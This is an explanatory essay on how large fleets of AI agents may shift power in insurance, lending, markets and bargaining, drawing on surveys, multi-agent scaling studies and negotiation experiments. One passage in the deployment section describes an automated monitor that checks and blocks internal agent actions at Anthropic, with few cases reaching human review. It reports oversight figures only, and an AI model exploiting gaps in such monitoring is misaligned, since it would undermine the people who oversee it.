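# How large deployments of autonomous AI agents shift power in markets, information and public services

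## Agents, deployers and the people they affect

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through software tools, such as a web browser, a database or a payment system, without a person approving each step. For example, while a chatbot can explain a shop's refund policy, an agent can also look up the order, decide whether the customer should get a refund, and send the money. A fleet is a large number of agents that one organisation runs at the same time. Companies already use agents to write software, answer customers and prepare credit decisions, and some of that work changes what other people can buy, learn or claim. The political question is whether running large fleets gives organisations control over markets, information and public services, and whether the people affected can do anything about it.

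### The parties

Suppose a health insurer has AI agents process its claims. In *Agentic AI*, a commentary on what companies actually run, Trent (2026) puts claims processing next in line after software engineering and customer support, with people still in the loop.

When a health insurer uses AI agents to handle claims, the company that builds the model or the agent and supplies it to the insurer is the provider. The insurer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the agents for its own purposes. It is also the principal, the party on whose behalf an agent should act. For example, a patient has an operation and the hospital sends the insurer the bill. An agent reads the file, requests a missing record from the hospital, compares the treatment with the policy and refuses to pay half of the bill. The patient and the hospital are affected parties, meaning people or organisations whose options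 or outcomes an agent changes but who neither run nor instruct it. The patient agreed to a policy, perhaps years before the insurer bought any agents, but never agreed to have an agent handle the claim.

An agent's deployer and its principal can be different parties. If the insurer's app offers an assistant that helps patients file claims, patients will reasonably think it works for them, but the insurer still runs it and writes its instructions. Roles can also overlap, since a provider can deploy its own agents, and the same person can be the principal of one agent and an affected party of another.

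Some real deployments have the same structure. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) reports that DBS, a Singaporean bank, uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, the papers that support a lending decision, and that its staff remain responsible for the final analysis. The affected party is the would-be borrower. Lorica adds that most published results of this kind come from vendors or the companies themselves and deserve some scepticism. Email is a more everyday case. *How we average 77,800 agent investigations a day on one shared harness* describes agents that the security company Abnormal AI uses to examine incoming messages for its customers. The figure in the title is the average for the month to 28 October 2026. The people who wrote the emails did not buy the service, and most of them will never know that an agent examined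 their messages.

### Power to and power over

A fleet of AI agents that settles claims in a minute instead of a week gives an insurer more power to achieve its own goals, but not necessarily power over patients. Much writing on AI and power treats the two as the same.

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026), the most developed treatment of unequal access to agents, starts from "power to". It describes human agency as people's capacity to pursue the goals they value in the way they desire, and AI agents matter in this account because they can extend that capacity. Power over someone is the ability to change what that person can do or get. For affected parties, the power asymmetry that matters is one in which one party can change another's options far more than that other party can change or contest them.

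Applying the definition to the insurer requires looking at what each side can do. The insurer's agents can delay or refuse a payment, or demand more records. The patient can telephone, appeal, complain to a regulator or change insurer at the end of the year. If appeals are cheap and quick and other insurers are glad to have the patient, the asymmetry is small, however many agents the insurer runs. It is large if an appeal takes months and no other insurer will cover the illness, and in that case it was large before anyone deployed an agent. Similarly, a landlord with one agent and the only flats in town may hold more power over a tenant than a software firm with ten thousand agents holds over anybody. The number of agents is not part of the definition, but it is a possible cause of asymmetry, and how strong a cause is an empirical question.

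Such an asymmetry of power can be legitimate. A tax office has power over taxpayers, but the law grants that power and courts can overrule the office. Philosophers who write about domination object to power that nobody can check, even when its holder behaves well.

### Availability, quality and quantity

Sharp and colleagues define agentic inequality as the gap in power and results that can arise when people differ on three dimensions: whether they have agents, how good those agents are, and how many they have.

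Availability has two layers. Structural availability means that a suitable agent exists for a given person, which requires that somebody sells it, the law permits it and the infrastructure to run it is in place. Accessibility means that the person can use it, given its price, the languages it supports and the skill it demands. Our patient may live in a country where an agent for insurance appeals is on sale and still be unable to afford or operate it. Sharp and colleagues add that access to a foundation model, the general-purpose AI model underneath an agent, is not enough. A working agent also needs scaffolding, the software that connects the model to tools and manages its steps, and only a few providers offer good scaffolding. The broad adoption figures in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), nearly 53% of the population and 88% of organisations, are therefore weak evidence about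 agents, because they count the use of generative AI, including asking a chatbot for recipes. Some people also choose not to use agents, so a gap in use does not always indicate a barrier.

Quality covers what a single agent can do and how it behaves. Sharp and colleagues split it into core intelligence (knowledge, reasoning, problem-solving), speed and throughput, reliability, tool use, and disposition, or behavioural tendencies. An aggressive agent, for example, may do well in a negotiation but badly at a help desk. Sharp and colleagues expect core intelligence and tool use to matter most for inequality. Gaps in the two can move in opposite directions, and there is some sign that they do. Stanford HAI finds the leading models nearly indistinguishable and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, more competitive than before. So the patient's agent may soon reason about as well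 as the insurer's. But even if intelligence gets cheaper, the insurer's agent can still open the policy file, the hospital's billing codes and ten years of earlier claims, while the patient's agent may have only the letter of refusal.

Quantity is the number of agents someone can run. More agents can work on a task along several paths at once, though the returns may fall sharply when the agents are very similar. Running more agents also costs more. Inc. Russia reports that the product chief of Cisco, the network equipment maker, feared overspending when 32,000 employees began to work with agents. Cisco now gives each manager a budget of tokens, the units providers use to bill for model use.

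In this scheme, dependence amplifies the other differences and is not a separate dimension. People with few other resources rely more on their agents, so a bad agent or an outage hurts them more. Skill also matters, because two people with identical agents can get quite different results if only one of them knows what to ask for and what to do with the output.

The framework sorts disparities that it describes as largely unmeasured. Its proposed indicators include deployment rates by income, the performance gap between free and premium agents on standard tasks, and the results of controlled experiments in which agents of different capability face each other.

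### Delegates rather than tools

Sharp and colleagues argue that unequal access to agents differs from the old digital divide over broadband because agents are delegates. A person with a better tool still has to do the work, so the hours in the day limit what the tool can add. A person who can hand fifty goals to fifty agents is more like an employer with a distributed workforce. They add that when both sides delegate, their agents can bid, plan and negotiate against one another at machine speed, so a contest once decided by two people's choices may be decided by which of them has the better agent.

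Several studies of AI at work found that it raised the productivity of less experienced staff, which could reduce inequality. But Sharp and colleagues point out that in those studies a person worked with a tool. They argue that it is far from clear that the levelling effect would survive a shift to systems built to run whole workflows with little human input.

Delegation is hardly new. The rich have always had lawyers, accountants and brokers, and Sharp and colleagues note that societies tolerate large differences in access to such help. They leave open whether the scale and autonomy of agents call for a stricter standard. These precedents are a good reason not to call the inequality "novel", but a weaker reason not to worry about it. A lawyer's time is scarce and expensive, even for an insurer, and agents could remove the scarcity that has kept most small disputes from becoming lopsided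 legal contests.

Sharp and colleagues argue in *Agentic Inequality* that agents may narrow existing gaps as well as widen them. An agent could read the policy, find the relevant clause and draft the appeal for a patient who would otherwise have paid an expert or, more likely, gone without help. Agents could also fill in forms and pursue benefits for people who now give up on the paperwork, compare prices and flag deceptive ones, and let a start-up run operations that once needed a large staff. Falling prices for running models widen access, as do interfaces that accept ordinary language. ChatGPT spread quickly in low- and middle-income countries, far beyond earlier and more technical AI tools. Sharp and colleagues still forecast continued inequality in the most valuable uses, alongside broad access to basic systems. One remedy they discuss is "universal basic agency", which would entitle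 every citizen to an agent of adequate quality.

### An earlier statement of the worry

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) raised this concern in February 2023, before systems of this kind were widely deployed to the public. It set out four characteristics that make a system more agentic: underspecification (it can reach a goal without being told how), directness of impact (it affects the world with no human in between), goal-directedness (it acts as if designed to achieve a particular objective) and long-term planning (it makes decisions that depend on one another over a long horizon). An older claims program that applies written rules scores high on directness of impact and low on underspecification. The imagined insurer's agent scores high on both because it is told to settle valid claims at low cost and left to work out the steps.

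They used "collective disempowerment" to mean a community's loss of the capacity to decide how to govern itself. They described two ways this could happen. Groups might hand decisions to systems whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct, so that people lose power altogether. Or power might concentrate in a "coding elite", the sociologists Burrell and Fourcade's term for the developers, executives, investors and professors who control the algorithms of digital life. They expected the second because industry already produced most large-scale machine-learning results, and because more agentic systems could take on tasks that software could not yet do, such as running a business. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) later argued that if a few companies and a few models dominate, a few actors may in effect make decisions that millions of people used to make separately.

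Chan and colleagues stressed that handing over decisions is a human choice and not inevitable. But their account does not distinguish designers from operators, which are different companies in the insurance case. The insurer decides what the agents do with claims, while the provider decides what the model can do and on what terms. If all insurers buy from the same two providers, it is not obvious whether the insurers or the providers end up with the power.

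### How widely organisations use agents

Deployment counts vary widely, partly because surveys count different things. Definitions of an AI agent are also vague and differ across fields, as *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) notes.

The largest recent survey of firms on agents comes from the consultancy McKinsey. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) defined agents as systems based on foundation models that act in the real world and can autonomously plan and execute several steps of a workflow. Of respondents at organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said that their organisation was scaling agents in one or more business functions, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share hardly changed and is now 22%. Sharp and colleagues worry about large players pulling ahead in this way, but the evidence is what 595 people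 at large organisations and 1,035 at smaller ones said about their employers. The results don't show how many agents each organisation runs, and a company with agents in one department counts the same as one with agents in ten. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* gives much lower shares for single functions, with 12% of all respondents reporting that they are scaling agents in IT and 3% in manufacturing. The insurance sample is 44 people, too few to show much about how insurers use agents to handle claims.

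A newer Deloitte survey comes closer to measuring the use of fleets. Of 501 executives, about 15% reported large-scale, coordinated use of several agents, 43% were expanding their use, and 42% were testing a small number, Inc. Russia reported in November 2026.

The US Census Bureau measures the broader question of whether firms use AI of any kind. In late 2025 its survey asked whether they had used AI "in producing goods and services" in the past two weeks. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* estimated from the answers in November 2025 that the share, weighted by employment, was 11% and falling. Most other estimates were higher, Mint adds, though several also pointed to stagnation. Ramp, a financial technology firm, found that AI use at American firms rose sharply to 40% in early 2025 and then levelled off. Some economists think the Census wording is too restrictive,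 since it is hard to know how managers interpret it. Its defenders answer that only the government can survey a representative sample of businesses. Sampling is a problem in newer figures too. In August 2026 Goldman Sachs found that 86% of the small businesses it surveyed used AI, but the respondents were alumni of its own training programme, and only 15% had fully integrated AI into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

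The best public figure for the size of a single fleet comes from Anthropic, the provider of the Claude models. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. An automated monitor checked every action before execution, making more than a billion decisions that month, and blocked about one in 47,000, or somewhat over 21,000. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of them to people. Anthropic's staff therefore look directly at a tiny part of what the fleet does. These agents did research and engineering inside the company, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. They did not decide claims or set prices. They add to Anthropic's power to build models,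 but any power over outsiders would have to come later, through what the company builds.

The same is true of much of the agent activity measured so far. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions agents take through Anthropic's public API, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Agents that write code mostly serve the organisation that runs them. Uses in which an outsider's options depend on the result make up a smaller share, at least on Anthropic's API, so figures on overall deployment cannot show how much power over others organisations gain by running fleets of agents.

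### Three claims to test

Warnings about fleets of agents make three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The first is that a fleet gives its deployer control, so that an insurer with thousands of agents can shift prices, payouts or what people read in ways that a rival with ordinary staff cannot. The second is that the people affected have no say, because they cannot refuse the agents or contest their decisions, and often cannot tell that agents are involved. The third and boldest is that fleets concentrate power. Anthropic has sketched a future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. In that future, a small group could do what now takes the cooperation of many employees.

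A deployer's power over the people it affects and its power over its competitors can change independently. If every insurer runs a fleet of agents, patients may lose their say while no insurer gains an advantage over its competitors. Or one insurer might take most of the market while its patients, with decent agents of their own, win more appeals than they do today.

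## What large numbers of agents add

A thousand agents can be worth a thousand times as much to an insurer as one agent, or only a few times as much, depending on the job. The gains add up if each agent handles a different claim, but extra agents add little if they all study the same claim and vote on it, because their opinions will be much the same.

A deployer can use a fleet of agents to search for one very good answer, to deal with many people at once, to create work for others, or to act sooner than anyone else. Sharp and colleagues attribute the advantage of having more agents mainly to search and speed. But the other two uses, dealing with many people and creating work for others, grow faster as the number of agents increases.

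### The best of many attempts

Suppose the insurer wants to refuse an expensive claim and needs the strongest argument its policy allows. It has agents draft arguments independently and sends the best one. Assume that the quality of the drafts follows a normal distribution with a mean of 60 points and a standard deviation of 10. On average, the best of 10 drafts scores about 75, the best of 100 about 85 and the best of 1,000 about 92, so each tenfold increase in spending adds fewer points than the last. For a large number of drafts n, the expected best score is roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. A patient who can afford 10 drafts of the same quality ends up 17 points behind an insurer that pays for 1,000, which is a real but modest gap for a hundredfold difference in spending.

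Extra attempts help more when only one has to succeed and the success is easy to recognise. If each attempt has a 1% chance of finding a clause that defeats the claim, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts finds it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is about 10% for 10 attempts, 63% for 100 and nearly 100% for 1,000. While the chance is still low, doubling the number of attempts almost doubles it.

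Picking the best draft also takes good judgement. If the insurer has only a rough score whose correlation with true quality is 0.5, the gain halves, and the top-scoring draft out of 1,000 is on average only 1.6 standard deviations better than the mean. An insurer that could judge quality perfectly would gain nearly as much from 10 drafts. Records of which past refusals patients challenged, and which of those challenges the insurer lost, may therefore help it more than another 990 agents.

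### Many dealings at once

The insurer also has contracts with, say, 10,000 clinics. If careful bargaining saves £40 on a contract but takes £100 of staff time, it isn't worth doing. If an agent does it for £1, the insurer gains £39 per contract, or £390 from 10 clinics and £390,000 from all of them. The gain per contract stays the same until the insurer runs out of clinics. Mass persuasion works the same way, with a separate message for each reader.

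These gains depend on how many counterparties a deployer has as well as how many agents it runs. A patient with one insurer has no use for a thousand negotiators, so coverage favours organisations that already deal with many people, even if agents cost everyone the same. Coverage also repeats mistakes, because if one agent misreads a standard clause, its copies will probably misread it in all 10,000 contracts.

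A group's output grows in proportion to its size only when its agents do separate jobs. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested agents that depended on one another's help. When the number of agents running OpenAI's o3-mini model doubled from 10 to 20, the group completed 82% more tasks, but a measure of its efficiency fell from 95% to 47%. With the same increase, groups running the larger o3 model more than doubled their output, from 34 tasks to 73, but still completed far fewer tasks than o3-mini groups of the same size.

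### Creating work for others

Suppose a company has its agents send 100,000 letters at £0.12 each, for a total of £12,000. If reading each letter takes £5 of staff time, the recipient spends £500,000, or about £42 for every pound the sender spent. Even poorly written letters can impose this cost if they look real enough that somebody must read them, and public offices often have to answer whoever writes.

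The recipient can also use automation. A filter that costs £0.10 a letter and safely discards 80% of them would cut the bill to £110,000, still nine times what the sender paid. If the recipient's own agents could answer every letter for £0.12, the two sides would pay the same. A fee of £5 a letter would pass the cost back to the sender, but it would also deter people with a genuine complaint and little money.

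The same imbalance can arise even when each person receives only one small request. An insurer's agent can ask for another medical record for a few pence, while the patient may spend an afternoon getting it from the hospital. If the insurer asks this of every patient, some will give up. Patients' agents could similarly burden insurers by filing appeals, especially where the law requires a doctor to review each one. In either case, the advantage lasts only while making a request is easier than answering it.

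### Why copies count for less

An insurer might instead ask 1,000 agents whether a claim is valid and average their estimates. Averaging works because independent errors cancel out, but copies of one model tend to make the same errors.

Statisticians adjust for correlated estimates with a correction that Leslie Kish set out in 1965 for surveys in which people from the same household or district give similar answers. If each estimate has variance σ² and every pair has correlation r, the average of n estimates has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. An average of m independent estimates has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r). With r = 0.1, estimates from 1,000 agents carry as much information as 9.9 independent ones. However many agents are added, m stays below 1/r, which is 10 in this example.

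In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) applied this correction to groups of up to 30 agents, mostly running small open-weight models. Each agent answered a question alone, then revised its answer twice after seeing what the others had written. With Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, the effective number of agents levelled off at about 1.2 on two sets of multiple-choice questions and 1.8 on maths problems. Debate made the copies even more alike, since 30 agents that revised their maths answers without seeing anyone else's counted as about six.

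This count measures agreement, and agents that all give the correct answer also agree. A low count therefore means that the extra agents were redundant, not that the group was wrong. But Bertalanič and Fortuna also found a ceiling when they looked only at whether the agents were right or wrong on the same questions. In the set-ups they tried, only mixing different models raised that ceiling.

Kish's correction applies to pooled judgements and has little bearing on the other uses of a fleet. When a fleet searches for the best draft, correlation multiplies the gain by √(1 − r), so at r = 0.1 the best of 1,000 drafts is still 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.2 for independent drafts. The loss becomes severe only when the drafts are nearly identical, with the gain falling to about 1.0 at r = 0.9. Correlation does not reduce the average gain across 10,000 separate negotiations,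 but it makes the outcomes riskier because they go wrong together.

### Experiments with groups of agents

*More Agents Is All You Need* (2024) contributed to interest in simply adding more agents. It asked a model the same question many times and chose the answer most similar to the rest. Later work has been more critical of the idea.

In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested groups of 2 to 16 agents on seven sets of questions, from school maths to medicine. They used three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The agents either voted once or debated for four rounds. In the simplest groups, all agents used the same model and instructions. Other groups mixed personas (such as an expert mathematician and a careful logician), models, or both.

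When 16 identical agents voted, they got 65.3% of the answers right on average. Groups with mixed personas needed 8 agents to match that score, groups with mixed models needed 4, and groups with both needed 2. The best fully mixed group reached 76.9%. Groups of identical agents stopped improving much at about 4 agents, and mixed groups at about 8.

The comparison probably overstates the benefit of diversity, because the score for identical groups is an average over the three models, including the weakest. A mixed group may do better partly because it contains a stronger model. A small test in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (Xu et al., 2026) also suggests that mixing models may help less than the comparison implies. It combined GPT-4o mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku, and on six benchmarks the mixture never clearly beat the best system that used only one of the two. The researchers'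 software designed the mixture automatically, though, and a different design might have performed better.

Many multi-agent systems consist of copies of one model with different instructions, such as a planner, a writer and a reviewer. In their main experiment, Xu and colleagues had a single agent play all the roles in turn within one conversation. On a set of hard maths problems, it solved 54.1%, against 53.4% for separate agents, at an estimated 17% lower cost. Separate agents must each reread the shared text, while a single conversation can reuse earlier computation. The estimate assumes ideal conditions, because GPT-4o mini runs on OpenAI's servers and its users cannot control that reuse. The result did not hold with another design, where the single agent's score on questions that combine several documents fell from 72.1 to 68.4. Still, an insurer's team of ten specialised copies may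 have no advantage over a patient's single agent with equally good instructions.

In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared a team of small agents with a single 32-billion-parameter agent that had the same kinds of tools. The team consisted of an 8-billion-parameter planner and three helpers that searched the web, ran code and read files. Both systems scored 23.0% on GAIA, a test of everyday assistant tasks. The team did better on competition maths, with 55% against 45%, and slightly worse on graduate-level science and on questions that require several lookups.

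The planner mattered far more than the helpers. When neither the planner nor the helpers reasoned step by step, the team's maths score dropped to 20%. Replacing the helpers with models about a fifth of their size left the GAIA score unchanged. These results support Sharp and colleagues' suggestion that quantity can make up for quality. But the team had only four members, and it succeeded because it divided the work well.

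The best evidence on much larger numbers of agents comes from software. In *Agensh* (2026), agents had six hours to rebuild pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. With the same underlying model and surrounding software, one agent's version passed 33.9% of the tests, 128 agents reached 50.9%, and 1,024 agents reached 55.1%. The total gain is large, but most of it came by 128 agents, and the eightfold increase after that added only about four points. Software also suits large groups unusually well, because programmers can divide it into parts and test each part.

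Good coordination helps too. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) reports that going from 1 to 16 agents raised scores on a difficult research task from 38.1% to 65.3%, though the gains on repairing software bugs stopped after eight. With a stronger model, Claude-5-Sonnet, eight coordinated agents scored 79.8% on the research task, while four working in parallel without the coordination method scored 72.0% using about the same amount of computing.

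Other designs did worse as they grew. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), groups made up of copies of one model improved up to a point and then declined, while their token use grew with the square of the number of copies. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) tried majority voting on each step an agent takes on a website. Ten votes per step raised success on one benchmark from 38.8% to 43.2%, and 20 votes added nothing. On another benchmark, success fell from 22.6% with one vote to 15.1% with 20, probably because votes split between actions that differed only in wording. In *EMS* (2026), going from 9 to 13 voting agents improved accuracy by 1.52% but used 29.9% more tokens.

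Better models may not make these schemes worthwhile. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports that coordination brings diminishing returns once a single agent is good enough at the task. A strong agent may soon leave little for a group to do on an ordinary insurance claim, though there is clearly more left to do on a software project the size of pandoc.

### Speed

Many agents can finish a job sooner if it can be divided among them, and the larger groups in *Agensh* did reach a given score in less time. However, many slow agents cannot react as quickly as one fast agent. Some of the best measurements of the value of reacting faster than a rival come from stock markets, although most of the trading programs there are far simpler than AI agents.

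When a share's price moves on one exchange, offers at the old price remain on other exchanges for a moment. Fast traders rush to accept them, while the firms that made the offers rush to cancel. Economists call trading on these outdated prices latency arbitrage. The competitors may all see the same news, and the fastest one gets the profit.

Ordinary market data don't show who lost a race to trade, because a failed order never changes the list of offers. To identify the losers, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill used the London Stock Exchange's complete message traffic in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (2021; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2022). The data included some 2.2 billion messages about the 350 largest listed companies over 43 trading days in 2015. The researchers counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same share at the same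 price, at least one succeeded and at least one failed, and the messages arrived too close together for the second to be a reaction to the first. They set the time limit at the exchange's processing time plus 29 microseconds, the fastest reaction they observed, with a maximum of 500 microseconds.

Shares in the 100 largest companies averaged 537 races a day each, about one a minute. The winner most often led by 5 to 10 microseconds. Races took up 0.043 seconds of each share's trading day but accounted for 22% of the trading volume.

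Three firms won about 55% of all races, and six won 82%. Those six also made up about 85% of the losers, so they were mostly racing one another. But other traders bore more of the costs. The six took about 80% of the shares on offer in races, though they had supplied only 42% of them.

The average race was worth only about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues put the total cost at roughly 0.5 basis points of trading volume (5p on every £1,000), or about £60 million a year in the UK. They extrapolated this to about $5 billion a year for stock markets worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. Market rules that ended the races would cut what investors pay to trade immediately, known as the cost of liquidity, by an estimated 17%. They thought these costs were too small for ordinary households to worry about when saving for retirement, though large investors would notice them. Electronic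 trading as a whole had made markets cheaper to trade in.

The races exist because exchanges handle orders continuously and one at a time, so a tiny lead can win the whole trade. An exchange that collected orders for a short interval and processed them together would make that lead worthless. The winning firms relied on microwave links, specialised hardware, computers next to the exchange, paid data feeds and skilled staff. A rival with a thousand ordinary trading programs would probably have lost almost every race. The figures are from one exchange in 2015, and today's shares may differ. But a similar advantage could arise wherever a service gives scarce things, such as hospital appointments or rented flats, to whoever asks first.

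### Number, money and access

Coverage and the burdens imposed on others come closest to being advantages that result from the number of agents alone. The agents can be ordinary copies of one another, and the thousandth can add about as much as the first. But coverage helps only a deployer that deals with many people or organizations, and the insurer already had its clinics and patients before it had any agents.

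Search depends more on money and data, because the returns to extra attempts fall steeply and good records help to identify the best result. Pooling judgements improves them only if the models differ, so a deployer may need access to several providers. Speed in the trading races came from money and privileged access to the exchange.

A thousand agents also cost about a thousand times as much as one if each uses the same number of tokens, and more if they spend a lot of time exchanging messages. Sharp and colleagues warn that high prices for large groups of agents could shut out individuals and small organisations. This disadvantage may matter little on a single claim, because a patient can get much of the benefit of search from ten attempts, and one capable agent can often match a team of copies. It matters more across thousands of claims, because the insurer can afford to contest every small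 bill, while each patient has to decide alone whether an appeal is worth an afternoon of their time.

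## Bargaining between stronger and weaker agents

When an insurer's agents bargain with 10,000 clinics, the clinics may use their own agents, which would probably be cheaper. The insurer's gain from each contract then depends partly on whose agent bargains better.

### What the two sides divide

Suppose a seller will take no less than $225,000 for a house and a buyer will pay no more than $235,000. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale. The $10,000 between the two limits is the surplus, and the price determines how they split it. At $230,000 each side gains $5,000, while at $233,000 the seller gains $8,000 and the buyer $2,000. This price increase of just over 1% moves 30% of the surplus from the buyer to the seller, so a small difference in price can make a deal very unequal.

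*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and four small OpenAI models bargained over a house. Neither side knew the other's limit. When people bargained with each other, the median price was $230,000, exactly halfway between the two limits. When copies of GPT-4.1-mini or GPT-4o-mini played both sides, the median was $225,000, the seller's minimum, so the buyer got the whole surplus. As sellers, several of the models often revealed their lowest price early, against their instructions.

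An agent can win more of the surplus by opening with an ambitious offer, keeping its own limit secret, conceding slowly or finding a second bidder. It also has to work out what each offer is worth. One would expect more capable models to do all of this better, and experiments with wide gaps in capability have mostly found that the stronger model gets more. Shah and colleagues concluded that more capable models do not bargain better, but they tested only small models, with narrower gaps in capability.

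### A market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real goods, including a snowboard, a broken folding bike and 19 ping-pong balls. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office each got $100 to spend and let Claude models trade for them. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, a workplace chat service, without consulting anyone.

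Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time, with the same people and belongings. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Opus or by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The participants learned only after a survey that one of the all-Opus markets was the real one. Agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people met to swap the goods.

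The comparison is fairly strong because the models were assigned at random, and the same person could have Opus in one market and Haiku in another. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. If the model made no difference, a gap that large would appear about once in a thousand such experiments. An item offered by Opus was also about seven percentage points more likely to sell, but that result fell just short of statistical significance.

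Opus also got better prices. Anthropic compared the prices of the same item under different agents across all 782 deals in the four markets. On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was $20.05 and the median was $12. In the most striking case, the same buyer paid $65 for the broken bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

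Opus agents sold to Haiku agents at an average price of $24.18, compared with $18.63 when they sold to other Opus agents. This 30% gap probably overstates the effect of the buyer's model, because the two averages cover different goods. In a like-for-like comparison, the weaker buyer accounts for only an estimated $2.45 of the $5.55 difference. Even that may be too high, since the agents chose which deals to pursue and Opus may have found better opportunities.

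Telling an agent to be tough made little difference. About 41% of participants gave this instruction, according to the blogger dgallitelli's reading of the experiment's technical appendix. Their goods sold for roughly $6 more, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the gain shrank to about $1 and was not statistically significant. Buyers who told their agents to be tough did not pay less either.

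The participants in Project Deal were Anthropic employees who volunteered to bargain with colleagues over small sums, partly with the company's money. Anthropic also provided both models and ran and analysed the experiment. dgallitelli says the company did not register its analysis in advance and has not released the data. Project Deal is therefore good evidence that a better agent can get better prices, but it gives only a weak indication of how much better those prices would be in ordinary commerce.

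Many purchases also involve no bargaining. Practical Ecommerce, a trade publication, doubts that online sellers could earn much more by using better agents. A shop that charges everyone the same posted price leaves an agent little to negotiate. Agents have more room to bargain over rents, salaries, used goods and contracts between businesses.

### Patience and rank

Walmart uses agents from the software company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026). Liang and Xu simulated 9,840 supply negotiations between agents running on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each negotiation, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. They bargain over the quantity and the total payment, and only the buyer knows whether demand will be high or low. If they fail to agree within ten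 rounds, both get nothing.

In most of these negotiations, delay makes a deal worth less to each agent. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.9, the deal loses a tenth of its value with every extra round. In the economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of alternating offers, the side that makes the first offer gets a share of (1 − b)/(1 − ab), where a is its own discount factor and b is the other side's. If both factors are 0.9, the first side gets 53% of the surplus. If the other side's factor drops to 0.4, the first side gets 94%, because the other side would lose 60% of the deal's value by waiting another round.

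Liang and Xu found that the stronger of two OpenAI models earned more by bargaining for longer. When GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, it took an average of 2.46 rounds to agree and kept 65% of the surplus, for an average profit of $931. When the two swapped roles, GPT-5-mini settled after an average of 2.03 rounds and kept 48%, for an average profit of $680. Since both models faced the same set of discount factors, the difference came from how they bargained.

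Weak models also accepted deals that were worse than no deal. When copies of the same model negotiated with each other, at least one side accepted a deal that lost it money in 19.2% of cases with the oldest models, 0.6% with mid-range models and none with the best. Two models that do not reason step by step before answering made nearly all of these mistakes.

Capability predicted bargaining results less well when the agents came from different providers. Liang and Xu paired GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max in 1,440 negotiations. All three are top models, and each had realised more than 98% of the possible surplus when bargaining with itself. Against the others, Gemini took 67% of the surplus as a buyer and 48% as a seller, GPT-5.2 took 55% and 43%, and Qwen took about 60% and only 27%. Gemini typically opened with an offer that would give it 82% to 92% of the surplus,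 while Qwen, when selling, tended to add a margin to its costs and wait for a reply.

Liang and Xu take this to mean that capability rank alone does not determine which model wins when the models come from different providers. But they never tested one provider's cheap model against another's best, so their results show only that models of similar rank can bargain very differently.

*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) provides evidence that a smaller model can outbargain a larger one. A model with 30 billion parameters, trained to negotiate, reached a deal with a stubborn seller in 40% of attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 6.6%, even when set to reason at length. This result covers only one type of opponent, but a deployer with records of many past negotiations could presumably train an agent in a similar way, which few of its customers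 could do.

Instructions mattered more in the supply negotiations than in Project Deal. Liang and Xu could explain only about 15% of the variation in the split, but the discount factors written into the agents' instructions accounted for 90% of that explained variation. A likely reason for the difference from Project Deal is that an agent can calculate with a discount factor, while an instruction to be aggressive may change little beyond the agent's tone. When delay reduced a deal's value only slightly, five of the nine models did better as buyers if their instructions made them less patient than their principals were. Finding such a setting takes many trial negotiations, which a large deployer can run more easily than someone buying a car.

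### Whose agent matters more

In an earlier experiment, the seller's choice of model affected the price far more than the buyer's. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models, from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's o3, bargain over real cars, electronics and homes. Changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer.

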